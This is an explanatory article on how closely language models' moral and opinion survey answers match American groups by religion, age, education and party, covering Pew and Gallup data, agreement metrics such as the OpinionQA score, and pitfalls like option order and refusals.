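# Which groups within a country share the moral judgments of language models: religion, age, education and partisanship

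## Moral judgments, survey groups and how Americans divide

A language model is a computer program that learns how to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, moral questions as well as factual ones. Because people disagree about morality, a model's judgment will be closer to some people's views than to others'. Over the past few years, researchers have tried to find out whose, usually by asking the same questions of models and of people whose religion, age, education and politics they know.

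*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports how 3,605 American adults judged abortion in a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Some 47% called it morally wrong, 21% called it morally acceptable and 31% said it was not a moral issue. A model that replies "morally wrong" gives the same answer as 78% of white evangelical Protestants and 11% of atheists, while "morally acceptable" matches 7% of the evangelicals and 43% of the atheists. None of the three answers has a majority in both groups.

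A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to represent. In persona prompting, researchers instead tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 70-year-old Republican who goes to church every week. This tests whether the model can reproduce a group's view on request. A model might do that quite well even if its default answer contradicts that view, and users who don't describe themselves get the default answer.

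The version of a model that researchers test also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever passage it receives and has no fixed role. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, or other rewards. A moral leaning could enter at either stage.

### The questions and where the human answers come from

Opinion surveys are the largest source of human answers to moral questions. The World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981, asks people to rate how justifiable 19 kinds of conduct are, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) turned these items into prompts. They wrote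 pairs of sentences about a country that differed only in a moral term, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and measured the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two. They averaged the results over five pairs of terms, which reduced the influence of any one wording. They could not access GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it for a number between -1 and +1 instead, and they warn that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. Their study compares countries, but the same items can be used to compare groups within a country because the survey also records each respondent's age, education and religion.

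Even for a simple survey question, the results depend a good deal on how researchers code the replies. Pew offers "not a moral issue" as a third option. Mohammadi and colleagues code it as 0, halfway between acceptable (+1) and unacceptable (-1), whereas Evans and Corichi combine it with "morally acceptable" as "not morally wrong". For Americans' answers on abortion, the first method gives an average of about -0.26, which leans towards condemnation, while the second counts 52% of the public as not condemning it. A model that replies "not a moral issue" would therefore count as moderate under Mohammadi and colleagues' coding and as permissive under Evans and Corichi's.

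A second kind of material comes from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Liberty was added later. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. They then rate how much they agree with a number of moral statements. Vignettes measure the same concerns more concretely. Each describes an act that violates one foundation, and the respondent rates how wrong it is.

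Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009) that liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weighed the five more evenly. The pattern appeared in ratings of moral relevance, in agreement with moral statements, in how much money people would want to break a taboo, and in the vocabulary of sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Most participants were volunteers on research websites, so the studies give poor estimates of how large the differences are nationally. But if the pattern is real, a model that judges every case by harm and fairness will be closer to liberals, even on questions that no party campaigns on.

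A third kind consists of everyday cases. Many come from a section of Reddit where people describe a quarrel with a relative, flatmate or colleague, and readers vote on who was in the wrong. These cases are probably closer to what users bring to a chatbot than a question about the death penalty is. But the forum's readers are not representative of any country, and the votes don't show the voters' age or religion, so researchers who want to compare groups have to recruit people to judge the cases.

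Finally, there are forced-choice dilemmas, in which the respondent must pick one of two bad outcomes, such as which of two groups of people a self-driving car hits when its brakes fail. The answers are easy to count, but hardly anyone faces such a situation.

Most of the American survey evidence comes from Pew's American Trends Panel, which also underlies OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset of survey questions with the answers of 60 American groups. Pew recruits the panel by post from a random sample of home addresses, and most members answer online. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report that 89% of the panel members Pew approached for the March 2025 wave responded. The rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match known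 figures for age, education, religious affiliation and party, which corrects for much of this, though less sociable or less patient people may still be underrepresented. The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, covers a much longer period. The European equivalent is the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in a changing set of countries about every two years since 2002.

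### How far Americans differ

The table below, taken from Evans and Corichi's *Appendix* (2026), gives the percentage of each group who call a behaviour morally wrong. The figures for homosexuality, assisted dying and the death penalty come from a second, larger Pew survey of 8,937 adults in May 2025.

| % "morally wrong" | All | White evangelical | All Christians | No religion | Republican | Democrat | Age 18–29 | Age 65+ |
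|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 47 | 78 | 59 | 23 | 71 | 24 | 40 | 49 |
| Homosexuality | 39 | 72 | 51 | 13 | 59 | 20 | 30 | 46 |
| Doctor-assisted dying | 35 | 60 | 46 | 12 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Divorce | 23 | 44 | 29 | 11 | 33 | 13 | 28 | 18 |
| Viewing pornography | 52 | 80 | 62 | 28 | 65 | 39 | 45 | 67 |
| Death penalty | 34 | 20 | 32 | 37 | 20 | 48 | 43 | 29 |
| Extramarital affair | 90 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 93 | 88 | 89 | 91 |

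Party divides Americans most on abortion, where Republicans and Democrats (each including the independents who lean their way) are 47 points apart. Christians and people without a religion are 36 points apart on it. On homosexuality the two gaps are almost equal, at 39 and 38 points. On assisted dying the religious gap is 34 points and the party gap is 25. The parties differ by 28 points on the death penalty, which Democrats judge more strictly, but Christians and the non-religious differ by only five. Views on affairs barely differ between these groups.

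Religion can look like a weaker or a stronger divider than party in the same data, depending on whether a study uses two religious categories or eight. The category "Christian" includes both white evangelicals and non-evangelical white Protestants, of whom only 39% call abortion wrong. White evangelicals and atheists differ by 67 percentage points on abortion and 69 on homosexuality, more than any party gap in these surveys.

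The polling firm Gallup finds wider party gaps than Pew. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll in which 49% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable and 41% called it morally wrong. Democrats were 55 points more likely than Republicans to find abortion acceptable, and 46 points more likely to accept gay or lesbian relations. The gaps are probably wider partly because Gallup reports independents separately, so the people it counts as Democrats and Republicans are more committed partisans. Its question also differs from Pew's. Gallup asks people to leave aside what the law should be, and it offers only two replies, recording "not a moral issue" only when someone volunteers it. One per cent did so for gay or lesbian relations in 2026, whereas 37% chose that reply about homosexuality when Pew offered it. About 750 people answer each Gallup item,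 which gives a margin of error of five points for the whole sample and more for each party.

Public opinion, the baseline for these comparisons, also changes. In the Gallup series, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations was 71% in 2022 and 62% in 2026, so a model could end up further from the public without changing its answers.

Age matters less on most of these questions, and the direction of the gap varies. People over 65 are more likely than those under 30 to object to homosexuality and, by 22 points, to pornography. Younger people are stricter about divorce, the death penalty, spanking children (35% against 18%) and being extremely rich (33% against 10%). The last of these is the largest age gap among the 15 behaviours that Evans and Corichi cover. Gallup found a similar mixture in 2025. Young adults were the most accepting age group on 11 of 20 behaviours, but they were less accepting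 than their elders of affairs and of medical testing on animals, and the age groups hardly differed on five others. Older people are stricter mainly about sexual matters. A study that tests a model mostly on sex and family life could easily find an age gap that would shrink or reverse on questions about punishment and wealth.

The evidence on education shows the direction of the difference more clearly than its size. Evans and colleagues surveyed people in 25 countries about nine behaviours, and for nearly all of the behaviours, people with less education were more likely to answer "unacceptable". Their main example is marijuana use, which 70% of adults in Mexico without a secondary education object to, compared with 39% of those with at least a secondary education. Less educated Americans are also more likely to object, although few Americans object at all.

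Affiliation is a rough measure of religion, since many people who call themselves Christian rarely attend church. In 2025, according to Gallup, 31% of Americans attended services weekly or nearly weekly and 57% seldom or never did. In a 2025 survey described by the National Catholic Reporter, 32% of weekly attenders wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 61% of people who attend between monthly and a few times a year and 76% of those who rarely or never attend. That question is about law, and people distinguish between law and morality. In the table above, 59% of Christians call abortion wrong, yet in Pew Research Center's *Religion and views on LGBTQ issues and abortion*, a 2023–24 survey, 52% of Christians wanted it legal in all or most cases. In an older Gallup analysis, 75% of weekly attenders called abortion morally wrong.

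### Overlapping traits

These traits are correlated. Pew Research Center's *Religion, partisanship and ideology* (2025) sorts Americans by how often they pray and attend services, how firmly they believe in God and how important they say religion is to them. Among white Americans, 77% of those at the religious end of this scale are Republicans or lean Republican, while 68% of those at the other end are Democrats or lean Democratic. Older Americans also tend to be more religious. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59% of the oldest Americans said they prayed every day and 43% attended services at least monthly, compared with 30% and 26% of people born between 1995 and 2002.

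A gap by age may therefore partly be a gap by religion or party. Evans and Corichi break the results down by age within each party, which allows a rough check. The oldest Americans are 16 points more likely than the youngest to say homosexuality is wrong. The gap is 11 points within each party, so holding party constant removes about a third of it. The youngest Republicans (54%) are still more than twice as likely as the oldest Democrats (25%) to object. On pornography, the age gap among Democrats is 26 points, wider than in the population as a whole, and the oldest Democrats (58%) object almost as often as the youngest Republicans (60%). Party cannot explain that age gap, though religion might.

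The Pew Research Center found that Black Americans are an exception to the general rule, since about three-quarters of them side with the Democratic Party whether they are highly religious or hardly religious. Among Black Protestants, 55% call homosexuality wrong and 52% say the same of assisted dying, compared with 20% and 23% of Democrats overall. On the death penalty, which 46% of Black Protestants reject, they are close to the Democratic average. A model whose judgments matched those of the average Democrat would therefore agree with this group on the death penalty but disagree with most of it on homosexuality, and a study that sorted people only by party would miss this difference.

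### Why some gap is unavoidable

Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether abortion is wrong. If it answers no, it agrees with 75% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, a gap of 46 points. If it answers yes, it agrees with 24% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans, a gap of 47 points in the other direction. The disagreement between the parties roughly determines the size of the gap, and the model's answer determines only which party it agrees with more. A model that gave each answer half the time would agree with about half of each party, which would close the gap, but its answer to a serious moral question would be random.

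Over a long list of questions, the gaps might cancel out if a model sided with most Republicans on abortion and most Democrats on the death penalty. They add up if its replies consistently lean towards the same group, so studies look at the direction and size of the gap over many questions. The choice of questions limits what these studies can find. On extramarital affairs, for example, no reply could produce a gap of more than about five points between the parties, however partisan the model.

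## How agreement between a model and a group is calculated

An agreement score, usually between 0 and 1, measures how close a model's answers are to those of a person or group. To calculate it, researchers ask the model survey questions, convert each reply into an answer (or into probabilities for several answers), compare it with the group's answers, and average over the questions. The choices they make at every step affect the score, sometimes by more than the differences in scores between groups.

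### From the question to the answer

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA and the method that many later studies follow. They show the model a Pew question with lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, so they can read off the probabilities of the letters without generating a reply. They ignore all other continuations and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. This gives a distribution, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, which they can compare with the distribution of answers in a group. Before rescaling, the letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, so for some base models much of the probability may have gone to continuations that did not answer the question.

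The main European study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), uses the models' written replies. The researchers put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and asked for a whole number on the survey's own scale. They asked each question 20 times and kept the most common answer. When a model wrote more than a number, a set of rules converted the text into a point on the scale. The researchers checked 127 of these replies by hand and found that the rules had converted 97.6% of them correctly.

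This method works with models whose makers don't release probabilities, but it ignores how consistently a model gives an answer. An answer that a model gives 11 times out of 20 counts the same as one it gives every time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%.

Written replies are also less practical for base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked models to rate short descriptions of people and situations. Base models gave far more invalid answers than tuned ones, often carrying on writing or listing several options. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore tend to rely on probabilities.

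### Comparing the answers

Santurkar and colleagues calculate the agreement between two distributions of answers as follows:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Q is the set of questions, and |Q| is the number of questions in it. Σ means that the part in square brackets is added up over every question q in Q. D₁(q) is the model's distribution over the options of question q, D₂(q) is the group's, and N is the number of options, excluding "refused". WD is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. With the options numbered from 1 to N, movement is the share of the distribution moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. The distance reaches its maximum of N − 1 when the model puts everything on the first option and the whole group chose the last, so dividing by N − 1 keeps the score between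 0 and 1.

The distance accounts for the order of the options, which simpler measures ignore. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should score better than one that answers "not at all". When the last option is something like "neither", which doesn't fit into the order, Santurkar and colleagues give it the average value of the others. This is the same kind of decision as coding "not a moral issue" as halfway between right and wrong.

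Wightman and colleagues start from individuals:

A(p, m, q) = 1 − |a(p, q) − a(m, q)| / R(q)

Here p is a person, m is a model and q is a question. The number the person chose is a(p, q), the model's most common answer is a(m, q), and the number of options is R(q). The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Averaging over the questions gives a score for each person, and averaging those scores over the people in a group gives the group's score. The individual scores can also be used to measure how well someone's country, age or religion predicts their agreement with a model.

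This formula divides by the number of options, whereas OpinionQA's divides by the largest possible distance, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same in both studies. On a five-point item the largest distance is 4, so the worst possible disagreement scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 instead of 0. On an 11-point item it scores 0.09. Differences between groups on a five-point item are also a fifth smaller than they would be with OpinionQA's formula.

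A third method correlates a group's average rating of each item with the model's rating. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that judged every act two points more harshly than the group would still correlate perfectly with it. The result also depends heavily on which items are in the list. Across the seven behaviours in the Pew table in the previous section, the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who answer "morally wrong" have a correlation of 0.51. Without extramarital affairs, which nearly everyone condemns, the correlation is −0.25. A few such items can make a model look close to every group.

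Whichever score they use, researchers compare groups mainly by differences in score. A group deviation is the group's score minus the whole population's, for the same model and questions. A within-country gap is the difference between the scores of two groups in the same country, such as religious and non-religious people.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey asks about abortion and offers four options, from 1 ("always acceptable") to 4 ("always wrong"). The table gives invented answers for two groups and two models, with scores from OpinionQA's formula.

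| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Group B | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% | | |
| Model with a view | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The quickest way to find the Wasserstein distance is to add up each row from the left and compare the running totals. For group A these are 40, 80 and 95, and for the model with a view they are 5, 100 and 100. The differences are 35, 20 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 0.60 of a step. Dividing by 3 gives 0.20, so the score is 0.80. For group B the differences are 5, 65 and 20 points, and the score is 0.70. The model leans towards "usually acceptable", so its score is higher with group A, the permissive group, as it should be.

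The second model picks answers at random, yet it scores 0.88 with group B and 0.78 with group A, a gap as large as the first model's but in the other direction. Group B scores higher because its answers are spread over all four options and centre near the middle of the scale, while group A's are bunched at one end. Someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the model shared group B's moral outlook. A group whose members all chose option 1 would score 0.50 with the random model. A group split equally between options 2 and 3 would score 0.83, as would one split equally between options 1 and 4.

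The measure can also give a model a higher score for having no view. Because members of each group disagree, a model that always gives the same answer can score at most 0.78 with either group. Random answers score the same with group A and higher with group B. A higher score with the general public may therefore only mean that a model is less decisive.

Some groups are much more united on moral questions than others. White evangelicals, for example, agree with one another about abortion far more than Americans as a whole do, so a model that answered at random would look further from evangelicals than from the public.

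The European formula gives each model a single answer, so an even spread can't arise in the same way, but a preference for middle answers has a similar effect. A model that always chose the midpoint of a five-point scale would never score below 0.6, and it would score highest with people who avoid the ends of the scale. Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores of such an imaginary model and concluded that such habits don't explain their main results, although they may contribute to some of the differences between groups.

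### Do real models answer at random?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether actual models behave like the random one in the example. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models, ranging from small base models to GPT-4, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance, employment and whether the person has given birth in the past year. People's answers split almost evenly on sex, but very few people have given birth in the past year. If a model reflected some population, its answers should also be split evenly on some questions and unevenly on others.

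When the researchers presented the answer options in the usual order, the models strongly favoured the option labelled A. The researchers therefore put the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders where there were too many, and averaged the results. They measured how evenly each model's answers were spread using entropy, scaled so that 1 means all options are equally likely and 0 means the model always picks the same one. After averaging, the base models scored close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. The answers of all the models, including the tuned ones, were closer to an even spread than to the answers of the US population or of any state's population.

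An even result here shows that the content of the options had little influence on the model's choice. It doesn't mean that the model wavers between answers, because a model that always picks A, whatever A stands for, will also get a perfectly even result once the order is shuffled.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that each model seemed closest to the groups whose own answers were spread most evenly across the options. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the Pew questions and 60 groups of OpinionQA, and again with international opinion surveys. In the Pew data, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers of the religious groups, and Santurkar and colleagues found both to be among the groups closest to base models. People over 65 have the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and the models seemed to represent them poorly. Older Americans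 may therefore seem neglected partly because they agree more with one another.

The objection is weaker for tuned models. Tuning made answers to the census questions less even, but it clearly brought them closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. A census form is an odd test for an assistant, though. An even spread is a reasonable response to a question about the sex of an unspecified person, whereas a model can have a consistent answer about whether divorce is wrong.

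The replication with opinion surveys also left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, including text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option in OpinionQA. Three large tuned models from Meta also deviated from the pattern on the Pew questions when the options were in their usual order.

Recent models seem to respond much more to the content of a question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their verdicts when a user pushes them, first asked each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 83% of the combinations of model and question, the verdict was the same all 33 times, which would be impossible for a model that chose by position. So the even-spread objection is serious for base models and for many of the tuned models of 2023, but it probably explains little of what a large model of 2026 does. The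 groups' own spread still affects the scores, however decisive the model, which is a good reason to also report the score a model with no view would get.

### The order of the options

Order effects can create a gap between groups because the options usually run from one end of a scale to the other. If the model in the example always chose option 3 instead of option 2 because of that option's position in the list, a gap of 0.10 in favour of group A would become one of 0.20 in favour of group B.

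Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in random order and report that the overall trends remained the same. But their figures contain at least one reversal. Text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's early tuned models, scored higher with Protestants (0.755) than with Muslims (0.729) in the usual order, but lower with Protestants (0.702) than with Muslims (0.717) after the shuffle. The differences between religious groups in these data are often only two or three hundredths, so small changes in the scores can reorder the groups.

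Later studies found larger effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), where models answered as members of particular groups, flipping the scale shifted the average answer by about 0.20.

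The order of the options mostly affects newer models less. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found an average preference of only about two percentage points for the first option. But the order shifted gpt-5-mini's answers by up to 23 points when the question called for a yes or no, and by 16 points in the opposite direction when the model had to restate its view in its own words.

Researchers can't assume the direction of the bias in advance and correct for it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found a bias toward later options, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found one toward option A. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this dispute, concludes that telling a model about the shuffling does not help, and that changing the order is the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's servers. However, averaging over both directions of a scale makes an answer that depends on position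 look moderate. Wightman and colleagues kept the European Social Survey's original order throughout and did not vary their prompts, so their study can't show how much the order affected its scores.

### Refusals

A refusal cannot be placed on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", so researchers usually leave it out. Santurkar and colleagues remove the "refused" option before they calculate agreement and report refusals separately. The refusal rate was 1.5% for the human respondents and 2% for text-davinci-003, but between 13% and 21% for the base models. The base models' figures are the probability they gave to the letter next to "refused". Because such models are known to choose letters for reasons unrelated to their meaning, the higher figures are weak evidence of reluctance to answer.

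A current assistant that declines to answer is more likely to be avoiding the topic. In the European study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues dropped the eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. Most of these concerned controversial subjects or particular institutions. One asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, and another asked respondents to place themselves between left and right. People also skipped these two more often than any other value question (13% and 15%).

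Dropping such questions removes some of the ones that divide groups most, so the remaining gaps may be too small. The effect is probably also uneven. If one model out of ten refuses a divisive question, the other nine lose an item that might have shown how they differ from religious or conservative respondents. But a question that a model refused 19 times out of 20 stays in the analysis, and the one answer it gave is treated as the model's view.

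Counting refusals as a middle answer would keep those questions in the calculation, but it would make a model that often refuses look moderate. It seems better to report the refusal rate for each topic next to the agreement score.

### Forced choices, free text and advice

Many studies prevent refusals by instructing the model to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice with the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire about economic and social attitudes. It found that most earlier studies using the test had forced models to pick one of its options, and that models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced. The answers also changed when the instruction to choose was reworded, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could reply in open-ended text.

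Khan and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known study by Mazeika and colleagues, which inferred models' values from choices such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold up when models could say they were indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing one of the two actions in a moral dilemma. It reports how often models give these answers, but leaves them out of its main result, the ranking of the models' values.

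People's answers also depend on the options offered, as the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results on homosexuality showed. A forced choice is therefore a fair basis for comparison if the respondents had the same options. But it may reveal little about what the model says to users, who rarely ask it multiple-choice questions.

Free-text replies are closer to how people ordinarily use models, but surveys contain no matching human answers. Researchers have to assign each reply to one of the survey's options and decide how to treat replies such as "it depends". Even so, the written reply is probably a better guide to a tuned model than the probabilities of its first word. Wang and colleagues, cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found in 2024 that these probabilities often do not match the answer the model goes on to write.

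It is less clear whether a model's stated answers predict the advice it gives. Santurkar and colleagues left this question open in 2023, and newer studies address it only indirectly. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks a model for a general principle, then presents the same choice in a concrete situation. It changes the drawbacks and social pressures step by step to see when the model departs from the principle. These situations are more lifelike than survey items, but the model still has to pick one of two options.

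Khan and colleagues also used a hiring task, which is closer to real use than a survey. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and then asked models which version they preferred. Like the survey answers, these indirect preferences were unstable when the question format changed. This is a reason to doubt that the models have consistent values that the surveys fail to detect, though choosing between cover letters differs from giving moral advice.

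A within-country gap in survey answers is therefore only weak evidence of a gap in advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to help a dying parent end her life may receive several paragraphs of considerations and no verdict. Standard opinion surveys do not record what people would say to a friend in that position, so to compare such a reply with a group's views, researchers would have to ask members of that group to judge the advice.

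## Sixty American groups compared with model opinions

The nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested with OpinionQA in 2023 are long out of date, but the study is still worth reading closely because few later papers compare models' default answers with the opinions of so many groups in one country.

### The questions, the groups and the models

The questions come from 15 surveys that Pew gave to its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each survey. Each focused on a subject such as guns, trust in science, race, privacy, family life or economic inequality. The researchers changed the wording as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and left out any whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

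The study defines the 60 groups using twelve traits: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, attendance at religious services, party, income and political ideology. Each group is based on only one trait, so the study has scores for Republicans and for people over 65 but not for Republicans over 65.

Few of the questions are about morality. Four are about abortion, ten about sexuality, twelve about religion and four about the justice system, compared with 73 about guns and 198 about news, social media and privacy. The sample question on abortion is whether it should be allowed in any situation, which is closer to a legal question than a moral one. Some questions on other topics call for a moral judgment, such as whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume, or whether engineering animals to grow organs for people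 takes technology too far.

Other questions are about the respondent's own life, such as how many of the guns in their home are loaded, how often they worry about debt, or how well "physically strong" describes them. A model has no home or debts, so its answers to these questions aren't opinions, but each counts as much towards the score as an answer about abortion. The average scores therefore measure how closely a model's survey answers in general resemble a group's, and are only weak evidence about moral judgments.

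Four of the nine models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The five tuned models were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The smallest had 350 million parameters and the largest 178 billion. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a base model that the study did not include, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 may therefore come partly from something other than tuning.

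### Distance from the public as a whole

The base models' opinions were closer to those of the American public as a whole than the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were. With the answer options in random order, the base model ada scored 0.814 and the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.682. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was.

For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues applied the same formula to pairs of human groups. The level of agreement between most models and the public was about the same as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, or between agnostics and Orthodox Christians on abortion.

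This comparison makes the models sound more extreme than they were. It compares an average over every topic in the dataset with a score for one of the topics that split Americans most. It also treats a lack of variety in a model's answers as disagreement. Text-davinci-003 nearly always favoured a single option, as one person would, and the worked example in the previous section showed how much that limits the score. A single member of Pew's panel would probably also be further from the public than any of the 60 groups.

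To try to separate the two effects, the researchers adjusted each group's distribution of answers so that nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer, then compared the result with the models' answers on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 came close to the adjusted views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which the researchers describe as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. The model therefore leaned towards liberals and also lacked the disagreement among them.

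### Scores by group

The table gives agreement scores for two base models and two tuned ones, with the options in Pew's usual order.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideology** | | | | |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
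| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| **Party** | | | | |
| Republican | 0.805 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.679 |
| Democrat | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| **Education** | | | | |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| High school graduate | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.690 |
| College graduate | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.766 | 0.710 |
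| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| **Family income** | | | | |
| Less than $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| **Age** | | | | |
| 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| 30–49 | 0.823 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| 50–64 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| 65 and over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
| **Attendance at services** | | | | |
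| More than once a week | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.689 |
| Once a week | 0.819 | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.696 |
| A few times a year | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.705 |
| Never | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.700 |
| **Religion** | | | | |
| Protestant | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.692 |
| Jewish | 0.800 | 0.772 | 0.758 | 0.706 |
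| Muslim | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.729 | 0.696 |
| Hindu | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.706 |
| Atheist | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.713 |
| Agnostic | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.699 |

Ada agreed most with moderates and somewhat more with conservatives than with liberals. Text-davinci-003, the tuned model, agreed most with liberals and steadily less with more conservative groups. But it agreed less than ada did with every ideological group, including liberals. Its score was 0.077 lower than ada's for liberals, the smallest drop, and 0.150 lower for the very conservative.

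Ada was closest to people who had not finished high school, who scored 0.035 higher than postgraduates, while with text-davinci-003 postgraduates scored 0.032 higher. Income shows a similar but smaller reversal. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resembled each other because they had learned from similar snapshots of the internet, and so from similar writers. The base models' answers were evenly spread, which may also explain why they were closer to less educated and poorer people, but text-davinci-003's closeness to graduates needs a different explanation. The researchers note that it is consistent with what OpenAI had published about the people who rated answers for an earlier tuned model, who were mostly young and college-educated, but they caution that OpenAI has not published who rated answers for the models they tested.

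These gaps are small in absolute terms. On a question with four options, the 0.039 gap between Democrats and Republicans means that Republicans' answers were about an eighth of a step further from text-davinci-003's than Democrats' answers were. The average includes many questions on which the parties hardly differ, so the gap must be larger on the questions that divide them.

The model ada agreed about equally with Americans who never attend religious services (0.815) and those who attend more than once a week (0.816). With text-davinci-002, agreement rose steadily as attendance fell, and the gap between these two groups was 0.018, almost as large as the party gap of 0.020. With text-davinci-003, the party gap doubled while the attendance gap shrank to 0.011. OpinionQA's scores probably understate how far the models' moral judgments were from those of churchgoers, because the dataset contains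 few of the moral questions on which religion divides Americans.

The results for smaller religions differ between OpenAI's two tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues write that these models agreed less with Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus, which is true of text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 scored higher with all three groups than with Protestants.

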